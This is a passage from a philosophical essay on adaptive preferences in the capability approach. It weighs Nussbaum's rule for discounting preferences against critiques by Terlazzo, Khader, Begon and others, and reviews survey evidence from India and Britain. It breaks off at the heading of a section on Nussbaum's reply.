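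The constitutional list would then be shorter, and a society could discount fewer preferences on political grounds. A government could set aside a habituated preference against girls' schooling because girls are equal citizens, but setting aside a habituated indifference to play would require telling people that they are wrong about how to live.

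## Does discounting a preference disrespect the person who holds it?

A government may have a purely political reason for guaranteeing girls' schooling and still insult the villager whose opinion it disregards. When Nussbaum adopted political liberalism, she changed her justification for the list of capabilities. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum still uses the list in the same perfectionist way to identify adaptive preferences. Terlazzo thinks the problem of adaptive preferences is the central motivation for the capability approach, so she offers a better account of them as a way to strengthen the approach, not to oppose it.

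### What might Nussbaum mean by an adaptive preference?

Nussbaum gives examples of adaptive preferences but no definition, so Terlazzo tries out several on her behalf. The broadest fits Nussbaum's writings of the early 1990s, which listed the things that make a life human. On this definition, anyone who fails to recognize the value of an item on the list has an adaptive preference, however she came to her view. This explains why such preferences are suspect, since they keep people from living in a fully human way. But a professor who has thought hard about play and decided it is a waste of time would also have an adaptive preference, although nobody has deprived him of anything.

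A political liberal would want a narrower definition. Terlazzo suggests that an adaptive preference might be a lack of desire for an item on the list, formed while the person lacked the capability for that item. The professor's preference no longer counts as adaptive, because he has always been free to play. With this definition, a political liberal can criticize people's opportunities without criticizing their values.

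Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's idea of capability leads back towards the broad definition, because many internal capabilities seem to include valuing the thing itself. She finds it hard to see how a woman could live as other people's equal if she does not see herself as one, or have the capability for sexual satisfaction if she thinks sex is dirty. Nussbaum encourages this reading when she writes that people's circumstances affect "what they hope for, what they love, what they fear". Terlazzo therefore settles on a third definition, on which an adaptive preference is a failure of internal capability that prevents someone from properly valuing an item on the list. If so, nobody can reject an item while having the capability for it, which makes the third definition more or less the same as the broad one.

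This argument has a gap, because someone can see what is valuable about an option and still reject it. Terlazzo says the internal capability requires "the space to value", meaning the ability to see an option as something to hope for. But a former priest may understand exactly what his old colleagues find in prayer and think they are mistaken. The gap is small for caring for other people, since caring about someone partly consists in valuing her, but it is wide for voting or owning property. Terlazzo's third definition therefore suits a few items better than the whole list. Nussbaum has made it easy to attribute the definition to her, however, by calling preferences that conflict with the list "inadequate" and "unwise".

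### Two kinds of respect

The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or of how well she does something, and we owe it only to people who earn it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, and we owe it to everybody. Terlazzo divides recognition respect into primary and secondary, though she does not mean that the second is less important. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect means treating them as authorities on their own good, whose view of it deserves to be taken seriously.

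Nussbaum's approach generally shows people primary recognition respect, since it leaves most adults free to decline what the government offers. Terlazzo's complaint is about secondary recognition respect. For example, a woman might, after careful thought, want to have her genitals cut because she finds uncut genitals ugly. Even if the government let her go ahead, it would still be telling her that her conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing.

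Terlazzo accepts that my neighbour can consider my religion nonsense without wronging me, since this is only a lack of appraisal respect. She does not accept the same about governments, because a state has no conscience of its own to exercise and has obligations to all its citizens. She thinks the rule that each American state has two senators is harmless to people who disagree with it, because it is only an arrangement for living together. By contrast, the claim in the Declaration of Independence that it is self-evident that all men are created equal is about moral truth, so it separates citizens with true beliefs from citizens with false ones.

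Terlazzo also relies on Rawls's account of self-respect, which includes a firm conviction that one's idea of the good is worth carrying out. That conviction is hard to keep up if the state has officially adopted an account of the good that conflicts with one's own. Telling a dissenter that she is wrong about only one thing won't console her if she has built her life around that thing. Even if the state admitted that it might be mistaken, she would still have to change her mind before it treated her view as one that might be true.

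This is close to Nussbaum's own objection to Raz, and it is a good one against any state that claims to know what makes life human. But the example of the Declaration suggests that Terlazzo draws the line in the wrong place. Rawls and Nussbaum both start from the equality of citizens, and Terlazzo's own demand that the state respect everyone rests on it too. A state that avoided affirming equality so as not to offend people who deny it would struggle to explain why it owed anyone respect. Terlazzo does allow that other obligations may sometimes outweigh the duty of respect, such as the post-war German state's duty to protect the people whom neo-Nazis target.

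### A label that comes off only if you change your mind

Terlazzo's strongest point concerns two people who hold the same opinion. Suppose Leela never went to school and believes girls should stay at home. At forty she joins a literacy class, and for the next ten years she reads newspapers and argues with her teacher. At fifty she still holds that belief. Anita, who has a university degree, believes the same.

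Nussbaum's rule does not settle Anita's case. If Anita has enough opportunities for her preference to count, she remains an authority on her own good, but Leela does not, because Leela's preference began in deprivation. On Terlazzo's third definition, Leela's preference stops being adaptive only when she repairs the failure of internal capability behind it, and she can do that only by coming to value schooling for girls. By then she would no longer hold the preference. Terlazzo says that Leela's preference is being held "hostage", because it would still count as adaptive if she thought it over and kept it.

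As a result, a woman who has already suffered an injustice can never get the state to take her view seriously, even though it would take the same view seriously from a woman who escaped that injustice. Terlazzo thinks this adds insult to injury. It also defeats what she sees as the purpose of talking about adaptive preferences, which is to notice when people have had no room to reconsider what they want and then give them that room, which Leela has already had for ten years.

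### What Nussbaum could reply

One could construct a reply for Nussbaum from remarks she made for other purposes, starting with the word "habituated". Her rule excludes habituated preferences against items on the list, and after ten years of argument Leela's opposition is no longer just a habit. The rule therefore no longer applies to it, and Leela has lost the label without changing her mind. To give this reply, Nussbaum would have to accept that Leela can have the internal capability for education without agreeing that girls should have it. She would also have to stop describing preferences as corrupt or unwise because of their content.

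Nussbaum could add that discounting a preference limits its role in politics and does not judge the person who holds it. She discusses a woman who put up with abuse, which the woman thought painful and bad but part of women's lot. Nussbaum says the woman's preference to put up with it "shouldn't have the same role in social policy" as a preference to defend one's bodily integrity. But in the same passage, Nussbaum says her approach seems to entail that there is something wrong with the woman's preference. The reply depends on the remark about policy, and this second remark weakens it.

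Her best point would be that Leela's opinion concerns other people. Secondary recognition respect treats someone as an authority on her own good, whereas a constitution settles what everybody is owed, so a government that guarantees schooling for girls does not contradict Leela about how she herself should live. Terlazzo says that a person's idea of the good deserves to be taken seriously within her own life "and perhaps beyond", but beyond her own life there are also other people's ideas of their good to consider, including her daughters'.

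None of this helps Leela as she was before the literacy class, when her opposition really was habitual. Nussbaum would have ignored that opposition but counted a townswoman's equally unthinking support. Nussbaum can say that equal citizenship gives the state a reason to guarantee schooling and that no such reason supports keeping girls at home. This is a respectable answer, and it doesn't require the state to call Leela's way of life inferior. But it justifies the guarantee without explaining why the townswoman's preference should count when Leela's doesn't.

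### Are these preferences really deformed?

The argument so far has assumed that women like Leela want roughly what observers think they want. In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) argues that Western feminists often get this wrong because they picture one of two imaginary women. The "prisoner of patriarchy" hates every restriction on her and obeys only under force. The "dupe of patriarchy" agrees with all of them because her culture has shaped her completely. Narayan thinks that most real women are neither, and that women in other countries differ from one another about as much as Western women do.

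Her main example is a group of Pirzada women in India who wear the burqa. They complain that it makes them giddy in hot weather, that they trip into drains because they can't see properly, and that they look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling and kept them ignorant of much that happens around them, and they call themselves "frogs in a well". Yet many would feel uncomfortable in public without the burqa, which is part of who they are in their community. It also lets a woman go out in a hurry without changing out of her old housework clothes, or slip off to the cinema with a friend while her husband, who could pass her in the street without recognizing her, thinks she is at the bazaar.

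Narayan describes these women as bargaining with patriarchy. The article *Bargaining with Patriarchy* compares the "rules of the game" under different forms of male dominance and treats women as strategists who try to get as much security as they can within their constraints. Narayan adds that these women usually choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, and that they lack the power to separate the parts they want from the rest.

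Some made-up numbers show why this matters for discounting. Suppose a woman values schooling at 3 and her family's approval at 5, and her family disapproves of school. Her options are

school without approval: 3  approval without school: 5

She stays at home, but she would go to school if she could have both schooling and what she keeps by staying at home, a combination worth 8 to her. An official who sees her at home may wrongly conclude that she has an adaptive preference against schooling. Her preferences don't need correcting, and Nussbaum's rule would not discount them.

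Narayan uses these cases mainly to oppose coercion. She thinks a normal adult's choice is autonomous enough to protect her from state interference as long as nobody literally forced her to make it, even if she was under heavy social pressure and had only one morally acceptable option. She asks readers who would welcome a ban on veils to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub their faces. This is a strong argument for primary recognition respect, but it applies less to Nussbaum's rule, which forces nobody to unveil.

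The philosopher H. E. Baber goes further and denies that most of the women in Nussbaum's examples prefer their deprivation. In her view, they are badly off because they aren't living the lives they would prefer if they had other options and knew about them. Khader objects that if development aimed to satisfy preferences, it would have to satisfy deformed ones too. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that this misunderstands both preference utilitarianism and the idea of a preference. If a preference is a ranking of alternatives rather than a felt desire, a woman can prefer clean water to dirty water without ever having longed for it. On this view, a utilitarian had a reason to build the women near Mahabubnagar a well before the government programme reached them. A utilitarian could also explain why a woman who stays with a violent husband to avoid destitution is badly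 off. She prefers a home with violence to no home, but she would prefer a home without violence to either.

This explains many cases more simply than adaptation does. It works less well for Leela, who knows that girls in the next town go to school and ranks that option lower. Baber also thinks that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are usually better off getting what they now want. That may be true of Leela's own life, but it is a poor reason to keep her daughters at home.

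Donald Bruckner thinks many preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, because we all adjust what we want, from food to careers, to what we can get. He distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones by whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. Leela, after ten years of argument, would easily pass this test. Bruckner admits that the notion of reflection needs more work, since people can reflect and still endorse something irrational, but requiring them to know everything relevant would be too demanding.

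His defence is limited because a preference can be sensible for a person to act on and still be a bad basis for deciding what she is owed. If a landlord will never let his tenants use the spring, they are wise to stop wanting it, but that doesn't give him a right to the spring.

### Unreliable about what?

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, builds a theory on the distinction between two kinds of adaptive preference. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, usually because she formed it irrationally. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. Begon thinks critics take capability theorists to be calling preferences well-being adaptive, when the theorists generally mean only that they are justice adaptive.

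A preference can be adaptive in either sense without being adaptive in the other, though some are adaptive in both, such as that of a kidnap victim who grows fond of her captor and no longer wants to leave. The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them, but nobody owes him grapes, so his preference is only well-being adaptive. Begon's example of the reverse is the widows in Bengal who complained less about their health than widowers did. Following Khader, she points out that a widow who gave her food to her children may have been acting rationally, because she cared more about them than about herself or expected them to look after her later. Her contentment could be a fair guide to her interests in a terrible situation, but it would still be a bad reason to spend the health budget on widowers.

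*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* takes a similar position. It accepts that adaptive preferences can be autonomous and have authority for the person who holds them, but it urges caution about some of the roles they play in politics.

Begon identifies a justice-adaptive preference by asking whether the person formed it without having the central capabilities up to the threshold. The person must have had the opportunity, but she doesn't have to value it. This answers Terlazzo's hostage objection, because once Leela has had a real opportunity for education, her continued opposition counts when people discuss which capabilities belong on the list. The answer is less reassuring for a woman who is seventy when the first school opens, because her exclusion is permanent in practice.

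Begon's test also depends on what counts as having a capability, which is hard to decide in the case of disability. Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach treats physical disability as the absence of a basic good such as health or bodily integrity. On that view, a blind woman who says she likes her life has come to prefer a worse life because her options are limited, and capability theorists would dismiss what she says as coping. Barnes thinks a preference is suspect when it results from a social wrong, as a captive's does, but not when it results from a fact about who the person is, even if that fact makes her life harder. She counts disability as such a fact, along with being gay.

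Begon replies that blind and deaf people need not lack any central capability. In practice they often lack several, such as good education or a chance of meaningful work, because other people have arranged society for those who see and hear. The capability to use the senses need not require all five. She and Barnes both cite a passage in which Helen Keller describes a world made of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". Keller was not rejecting the use of her senses, so Begon would have no reason to discount her preference. Nussbaum insists that disabled people can have the whole range of central capabilities, and Begon thinks Barnes is uncharitable in not discussing this.

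Begon treats chronic pain and severe paralysis differently, because they take away a central capability no matter how well society is arranged. If a man in constant pain said that freedom from pain was inessential to a good life, she would not let his view count against including it on the list. She thinks his experience is too unusual to determine what everyone else is owed, but she doesn't think he is irrational, or even wrong about his own life. She also doubts that many people in his position would say this.

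But Begon's test is unequal. People who reject a capability must have had it, while people who consider it essential need not have lived without it. Most hearing people who think deafness is a tragedy have never been deaf. If experience makes testimony reliable, the best witnesses are people who have lived both ways, such as those who lost their hearing at thirty, and Begon should give their views extra attention whichever side they take.

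### Talking to her, or imagining her in better conditions

Khader keeps a modest form of the perfectionism that Terlazzo wants to remove. It is modest because her definition of adaptive preferences is based on the conditions in which a preference formed as well as its effect on flourishing. She thinks Nussbaum was wrong to turn away from perfectionism, and that Nussbaum's method of drawing up the list of capabilities is elitist.

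Khader rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, according to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She considers some theories of autonomy implausible or useless in development work, and thinks others would lead to objectionable ways of changing what people want. Someone who believes a woman cannot think for herself has little reason to consult her. Khader wants outsiders to deliberate with oppressed people about what stops them from living a life they would consider flourishing, in keeping with their own cultural values.

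The habit that Khader opposes is common. An essay in The Philosopher quotes a claim that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they are unable to negotiate and make decisions about their lives. The essay argues that such stories lead us to doubt whether women in poor countries really make choices. They also draw attention away from more ordinary explanations, such as school fees and the distance to school.

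Terlazzo calls Khader's account otherwise excellent but thinks its perfectionism undermines it. Khader escapes the hostage objection because, on her definition, a preference that someone would have formed in good conditions anyway is not adaptive. But a perfectionist may not be able to explain this exemption. If a preference is a problem because it damages a person's flourishing, it does just as much damage when she would have formed it in good conditions. Khader could answer that directing one's own life is part of flourishing, but then she must say how much damage self-direction can outweigh.

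Terlazzo sketches her own proposal, which drops flourishing from the definition. She suggests that the standard examples all involve preferences that people would be very unlikely to want if they reflected on them carefully in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's would still be useful as a working guide to what tends to prevent such reflection. Illiteracy would be on it because a woman who can't read has a harder time finding out what else she might want. The state would not be claiming that reading makes a life good. If the woman reflected in better circumstances and kept her preference, the state would have to accept it as her own.

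This is the most respectful of the three proposals and the hardest to apply. Someone must decide which circumstances are better, and values can easily enter that decision, as they do in Brandt's therapy. A person's judgement after such a change may also have less authority than it seems to. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone when judged from one point in her life and bad when judged from another, because some experiences transform what people care about. If schooling would leave Leela horrified by her old opinions, that is relevant, but it is odd to treat her horror as what she really preferred before.

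### Leela's daughters

Before the literacy class, Leela has two daughters, aged eight and ten, and wants to keep both at home. Her country is deciding whether to guarantee schooling for girls, and an official asks what she thinks.

If the official follows Begon, he asks whether Leela ever had a real opportunity to go to school. She didn't, so her preference is justice adaptive, and it gives the country no reason to leave schooling off the list. He doesn't have to tell her that she is wrong about her interests or her daughters' prospects. She may know that local families won't accept an educated bride. This approach becomes awkward ten years later, when Leela has had her literacy class and her opinion counts against schooling for other people's daughters as well as her own, as Anita's always did. Begon's test for adaptation doesn't stop well-educated people from removing a guarantee that children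 depend on, so she needs a further principle.

An official who has read Khader stays longer and asks why. If Leela says the school is an hour's walk away and boys have attacked girls on the road, she has made a trade-off, and the remedy is a nearer school or a safe bus. If she says girls have no use for reading, he keeps talking to her, and because he has a view about basic flourishing, he is willing to say he disagrees. According to Begon, Khader thinks feminists use the idea of adaptive preferences to pick out self-regarding preferences that deserve social concern. Leela's preference is mostly about her daughters, so Khader's account may explain why she minds her own lack of schooling so little better than it explains what to do about them. The approach is also too slow for people drafting a constitution, who can't talk with everyone in a country the way a practitioner can in a village.

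On Terlazzo's proposal, the official has to estimate what Leela would want after reflecting in better circumstances. He does this by looking at women who grew up in similar villages but went to school, earn their own money and have had time to think. If ninety out of a hundred of them send their daughters to school, he has some reason to presume that Leela's preference is adaptive. He should offer her the class and the income, and if she still holds the same preference afterwards, he should stop calling it adaptive. He would then owe her respect as an authority on her own good, but that authority would not extend to the good of the two girls, who have not yet had a chance to form a view.

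The most important fact for the daughters, then, is that they are separate people from Leela. All three officials can support the school without thinking that their mother is a fool. They disagree more about what they owe Leela. Begon's official must give her an opportunity before her opinion can count, Khader's must have a conversation with her, and Terlazzo's must give her the chance to prove his presumption wrong. That presumption depends on ninety of the hundred women having sent their daughters to school. If only forty had, he would have no good reason to think that Leela's opinion was a product of her deprivation.

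## How far do deprived people's preferences really adapt?

It is a question of fact whether ninety or forty of a hundred women like Leela would send their daughters to school once they had been to school themselves. Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences have mostly relied on a few striking surveys and interviews. Economists and sociologists have since studied larger samples, but much of their research measures something other than preferences.

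People's satisfaction and aspirations may adapt to deprivation even when their preferences between specific options do not. A woman who walks an hour each way to fetch water, for example, may rate her satisfaction with her life at seven out of ten because she is used to the walk. She may hope only that the stream won't dry up this summer, because nobody she knows has ever had a tap. But if asked to choose between a tap and a new road, she may choose the tap at once.

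Only this last kind of adaptation is directly relevant to discounting preferences. A government would overlook this woman if it spent its money where satisfaction was lowest, or if it waited for people to ask for things. But if it let her vote for the tap or the road, it would have no reason to give her vote less weight. Evidence that deprived people are surprisingly content, or hope for very little, supports Sen's objection to measuring well-being by happiness, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences should count for less.

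### The widows and widowers of 1944

The best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people there, including many widows and widowers, about their health. Nussbaum reports that 45.6 per cent of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen gives the same figure for the widows but 48.5 per cent for the widowers. In his breakdown, 45.6 per cent of the widowers chose "indifferent", and none of the widows did. He found the difference in "indifferent" answers more revealing, because there are fairly objective standards for being ill, whereas whether someone calls her health indifferent depends more on what she expects.

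Sen used the survey to argue that measuring well-being by utility can hide deprivation. But the widows only rated their health and were never asked to choose between a doctor and something else. A widow who called her health good might still have ranked a free clinic above every alternative.

There are also explanations that don't involve adaptation. A widow who depended on her in-laws for food had good reason not to complain to a stranger, particularly if they were listening. She may also have understood the question differently. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the observation that a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare may find the question unintelligible, or may answer for her whole family. He denies that this makes personal welfare a meaningless idea in such societies, partly because women's perceptions can change quickly when they take paid work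 or get involved in politics. Still, a widow who answered for her family told us little about how she regarded her own body.

The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to expectations. Sen describes this kind of error in another survey from the same famine, which asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died. The results suggested that far more men than women had died. But most of the people receiving food seem to have been women, and a woman typically has more male than female relatives in her immediate family because she has a husband. More complete records indicate that the sex ratio of famine deaths was much the same as in normal times. The health survey may have a similar flaw. Widowers could remarry much more easily than widows, and healthy widowers presumably more easily than sick ones, so the men who were still widowers in 1944 may have been unusually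 old or unwell.

It would help to know how healthy the widows really were, but later research on Indian widows gives a mixed picture. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* (1997) used national data on household spending and found no evidence that widows were concentrated in poor households. However, spending per head doesn't show how a household divides its food, and a widow may get the smallest share. *Widow and Widower Mortality in India* checked whether people interviewed in 2004–5 were still alive seven years later. Between the ages of 25 and 59, widowhood was associated with a higher risk of death, but the increase was slightly smaller for women than for men. Among people over 60, differences in age, social position and place of residence accounted for the extra deaths of both widows and widowers.

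This makes it more plausible that some of the widowers in 1944 were right about their poor health. But the mortality study compares widowed people with married people of the same sex, and it describes India sixty years later. A difference in health is also unlikely to fully explain the gap between 45.6 per cent in one group and zero in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from how people answered, though the survey can't distinguish widows who had stopped noticing that they were unwell from widows who noticed and kept quiet.

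Sen writes that it can be a serious error to treat a lack of protest as evidence that there is no inequality. Treating it as evidence that people have adapted would also be an error.

### Why do people in Kerala report so much illness?

Sen found a similar pattern when he compared Indian states. Kerala had both the highest life expectancy and the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives were much shorter and medical services were poor, had one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen argues that people with schooling and access to doctors know more about disease and expect better health. Someone in Bihar who has coughed for years may think coughing is a normal part of getting old.

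Some of the difference in reported illness may be real, since people who live longer have more time to develop arthritis and diabetes, and people who have seen a doctor have diagnoses to report. But it would be absurd to conclude that Bihar was the healthier state, so Sen is right that a health ministry shouldn't distribute its budget according to how much illness people report.

The comparison tells us less about what people in Bihar want. The man with the cough has a false belief about what is normal, the kind Harsanyi would correct before consulting anyone's preferences. If a doctor told him the cough was treatable, he would probably want treatment. His low expectations don't justify discounting his vote, though they are a good reason to send him a doctor.

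### Ten years of British incomes

The 1944 survey and the comparison of states both look at different people at one time. Panel data, which follow the same people for years, are better suited to studying adaptation because they show what each person has been used to. *One man's rags are another man's riches* (Burchardt 2004; journal version 2005) used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to compare how people with the same current income rated their financial situation, depending on how their incomes had changed over the previous one to nine years. It controlled for changes in need, such as a new child or a disability, and for some people's tendency to give higher ratings than others whatever their circumstances.

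Suppose Ann, Bill and Carol all live on £300 a week. Ann has always had about that much, Bill used to have £500, and Carol used to have £150. If people judge their income against what they are used to, Bill should be less satisfied than Ann and Carol more satisfied than her. As Bill and Carol adapt to their new incomes, these differences should fade.

Burchardt found that people like Bill were less satisfied than people like Ann, both a year after the fall in income and over longer periods. People like Carol were less satisfied than people like Ann in the first year, which is hard to explain, and no more satisfied over longer periods. Burchardt concludes that people adapt to rising incomes but much less to falling ones. She doesn't think the short-term results are firm evidence of adaptation.

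This result fits poorly with the usual view that deprived people get used to having little, because Bill hadn't got used to it. Burchardt still thinks the results are a reason to distrust satisfaction scores, because Carol's score doesn't reflect how much poorer she was than Ann for years. She recommends an objective standard like the one the capability approach offers. Her evidence supports this, but for a different reason from Sen's, since he worried mainly that poor people would be too contented.

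The study also provides little evidence about lifelong deprivation. A woman who has been poor since birth, like the women near Mahabubnagar, belongs with the people whose incomes have stayed the same, and nobody knows how she would have rated her finances if she had grown up rich. Carol's long-term result could also be interpreted differently, since she would give the same rating as Ann if people judged their finances only by their current income.

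Kelly (2014), in *Subjective Well being and the Measurement of Poverty*, worries that governments will come to prefer satisfaction scores to measures of low income and material deprivation. People tend to rate their situation against that of similar people and what they have come to expect. A common measure of deprivation is based instead on "enforced lack". Someone counts as deprived if she goes without, say, a warm coat because she can't afford one, but not if she says she doesn't want one.

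This question comes closer to measuring preferences, but adaptation could distort the answers. If 20 per cent of poor people and 5 per cent of rich people said they didn't want a warm coat, some of the poor would probably have stopped wanting what they couldn't buy. Others might be embarrassed to admit they can't afford a coat. A researcher could find out more by offering a free coat to everyone who said they didn't want one.

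### What sixteen-year-olds aim for

Better evidence of adaptation comes from young people's plans. In the LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns describes a 2009 study by Burchardt that used the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in a single week of that year. The aspirations of those who could say what their goals were depended on their socio-economic background and experience. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experiences of inequality strongly influenced whether they stayed.

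The teenagers who left school came disproportionately from families that had been poor, and both Burchardt and Robeyns regard such a systematic pattern as a sign of injustice. A government that counted only opportunities would miss the pattern, because it would see only teenagers with the same choice, some of whom chose to leave.

This is a choice between options, which makes it closer than a satisfaction score to what discounting requires. But a teenager from a poor family may have the same preferences as a richer classmate and still leave school because his mother needs his wages for the rent. That is a sensible decision, and he may regret having to make it. Whether he has adapted depends on what he would do if someone else paid the rent. Even a boy who has lost interest in school may not object to its being available, so Nussbaum's rule would have nothing to discount.

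Robeyns thinks adaptive preferences are real, but she also cites a more sceptical assessment by David Clark, who studies poverty and development. Clark concluded in 2009 that the available evidence gave only limited support to the adaptation argument and was not always easy to interpret. He was writing about development studies, where people most often appeal to the argument.

### What women do with money and rights

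If deprivation had taught women not to care about their own health or independence, giving them more power should make little difference at first. *Why Are Older Women Missing in India?* examines a closely related case, the legal reforms in several Indian states between 1976 and 2005 that let daughters inherit on the same terms as sons. In a national health survey from 2005–6, women exposed to these reforms had a higher body mass index and were less likely to be underweight or anaemic, which the study attributes to their stronger bargaining position at home.

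A natural interpretation is that these women had always wanted enough to eat and could now insist on it. If so, they had been thin because they lacked power, and their preferences hadn't adapted. But the reforms might also have changed what the women thought they deserved. Sen suggests that a woman who earns money outside the home can manage better if her marriage breaks down, may see her own interests more clearly, and may get more credit from her family for what she contributes. An inheritance could have similar effects. The women would gain weight in either case, so we can't tell from the health data how much their preferences had to change.

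Sen's examples suggest that what a woman thinks of her work matters as well as the money. He cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most said their families treated them better because of their earnings, and a substantial proportion thought women should have a recognized economic role and an independent income. By contrast, Maria Mies found that women in Narsapur who made lace for the world market at home, supposedly in their spare time, saw it as a supplement to their husbands' work and gained little bargaining power from it. The lace makers are probably a better example of adaptation than the 1944 widows, because they had accepted a view of their work that kept their wages down, though accepting that view is different from preferring low wages.

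International surveys measure support for one item on Nussbaum's list more directly, women's freedom to work outside the home. In some sixty countries, most women and most men say they support it. Women's support tends to exceed men's by more in societies where the sexes are less equal, and the gap is more than thirty percentage points in Jordan and Algeria. If exclusion reliably made women stop wanting this freedom, we would expect the gap to be small there. People in these surveys also often underestimate how many men agree with them, which may help explain why women who want to work don't say so.

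There is less evidence for Nussbaum's claim that people seldom want to give up a central capability once they have it. The cigarette workers seem to have wanted to keep their incomes, and Burchardt's respondents disliked losing theirs, but habit alone could explain both.

Inherited land would be a better test. In parts of northern India, custom expects a sister to sign her share over to her brothers, and many women do. A woman who does this is exchanging land for insurance, since her brothers may be the only people who would take her in if her marriage failed, and they may refuse if she has kept part of the farm. Giving up her legal right to the land therefore need not contradict Nussbaum's claim. Like the lawyer who leaves her job to keep house, she might be horrified by a law that took the right away.

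### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum relies less on surveys than on conversations, especially with two poor Indian women. One of them, Vasanti, lived in Ahmedabad and is her example of a woman who thought abuse was part of a woman's life. Vasanti's husband drank, gambled and beat her. Eventually she left him and went back to her family, where she earned a little by sewing. She later borrowed money from the Self-Employed Women's Association, a union for poor working women, to repay a loan from her brothers.

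Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, Kerala, for most of her working life. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and promoted only men to the skilled job of moulding bricks. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest or waste energy getting upset, because she thought nothing could change.

A survey might record both women as "not dissatisfied" and miss what these interviews show about their views. Vasanti knew that the beatings were bad but did not think of them as a violation of her rights. Jayamma kept silent because of what she judged to be possible, and her judgement was reasonable given how women were treated at the kiln. Nussbaum's accounts show that a person can live with serious injustice for decades without complaining, and they give some idea of what this is like.

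It is less clear that either woman had an adaptive preference in the sense that matters for discounting. Nobody offered Jayamma a choice between equal and unequal pay. If she would have taken equal pay, her aspirations had adapted but her preference had not. Vasanti may always have preferred a life without beatings and left when she could afford to. Baber interprets many of Nussbaum's examples this way, and Vasanti's story fits Baber's interpretation at least as well as Nussbaum's.

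Two interviews also can't show how common such cases are. If one poor woman in a hundred had adapted, someone with good local contacts could still find two of them. Women who have joined a union that fights for their rights are likely to see their past differently from women who never joined. And like the women near Mahabubnagar, Vasanti was recalling her earlier views after her life had changed. A woman who stayed with a violent husband and thinks she was right to stay is much harder for a visiting philosopher to meet. Two women are enough to illustrate an argument, which is mainly how Nussbaum uses them, but they would not justify an official in assuming that other brick carriers have the same history.

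### One woman at a time

In the LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns reports Khader's warning that an official deciding about a particular woman could make three mistakes. He may mistake a constraint for a feature of her psychology, as when a girl misses school because there is no bus. He may overlook a trade-off, such as giving up land in return for a brother's protection. Or he may fail to recognize a good life because it belongs to another culture or class.

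Changing one thing at a time can help him avoid the first two mistakes. He can ask what she would choose if the bus were free, or if her brothers promised to support her whatever she did with the land. If her answer changes, she was responding to her circumstances. If it doesn't, she may have adapted, or she may mean what she says. Hypothetical questions are hard for someone who has never had such a choice, and she may not believe her brothers would keep their promise.

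Discussing people's lives with them over time is better than labelling their preferences from outside. Robeyns points to Ina Conradie's work with women in a South African township as an example of this approach. But such discussions can also change what someone wants. If a woman rejects schooling in January and supports it in June, she may have discovered what she wanted all along, or the discussions may have persuaded her.

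Large surveys avoid this problem by comparing groups, but their results don't transfer neatly to individuals. Suppose that 60 of 100 women who never went to school oppose guaranteeing it for girls, and that only 10 of 100 otherwise similar women who did go to school oppose it. If schooling explains the whole difference and never turns anyone against the guarantee, then the share of the sixty who would have thought differently with an education is

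(60 − 10) / 60 ≈ 83%

An official who assumes that all sixty women have adapted will be right about fifty and wrong about ten, and he can't tell from the survey which ten. He can't reliably find them by looking for the women who give the best reasons, because one woman may be repeating arguments she learned from her husband, while another may have thought about the matter for years and still find it hard to explain her view to an official.

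## Who should choose the list, and by what method?

An official who can't tell which of the sixty women have adapted their preferences could instead rely on a list of capabilities that everyone is owed. But whoever writes the list will have habits and blind spots too. Sen wants public discussion to decide what goes on it. Nussbaum thinks a philosopher can justify a list first and then let the public debate it.

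### Sen's case against one fixed list

Sen does not object to lists as such. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen 2005) mentions several he drew up himself, with items such as being well nourished, moving around, getting an education and taking part in public life. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help design what became the United Nations' Human Development Index. They kept its list of capabilities very short because they wanted a rough measure of basic quality of life that they could calculate from existing statistics. Sen also calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for specifying minimal rights against deprivation.

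Sen rejects a single list that theorists draw up without public discussion and treat as complete and permanent. Leaving a capability off such a list amounts to giving it zero weight in every evaluation, whatever its purpose or people's living conditions. He thinks such a list is dogmatic for three reasons. First, people use lists for different purposes, and a measure of poverty needn't contain the same items as a bill of rights. Second, conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but the internet has made that ability important to all Indians. Third, discussion can help people notice freedoms they had overlooked. Sen credits feminist economists with drawing attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers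 had hardly recognized.

Agreeing on a list would not settle how much each item counts. Sen would give priority to food where people are dying of hunger, but perhaps to shelter where they are well fed and have no protection from the weather. He also rejects a strict ranking, since putting food first would make the tiniest improvement in nourishment outweigh any improvement in shelter. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) objects to treating any list as "fixed and final".

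### Nussbaum's reply

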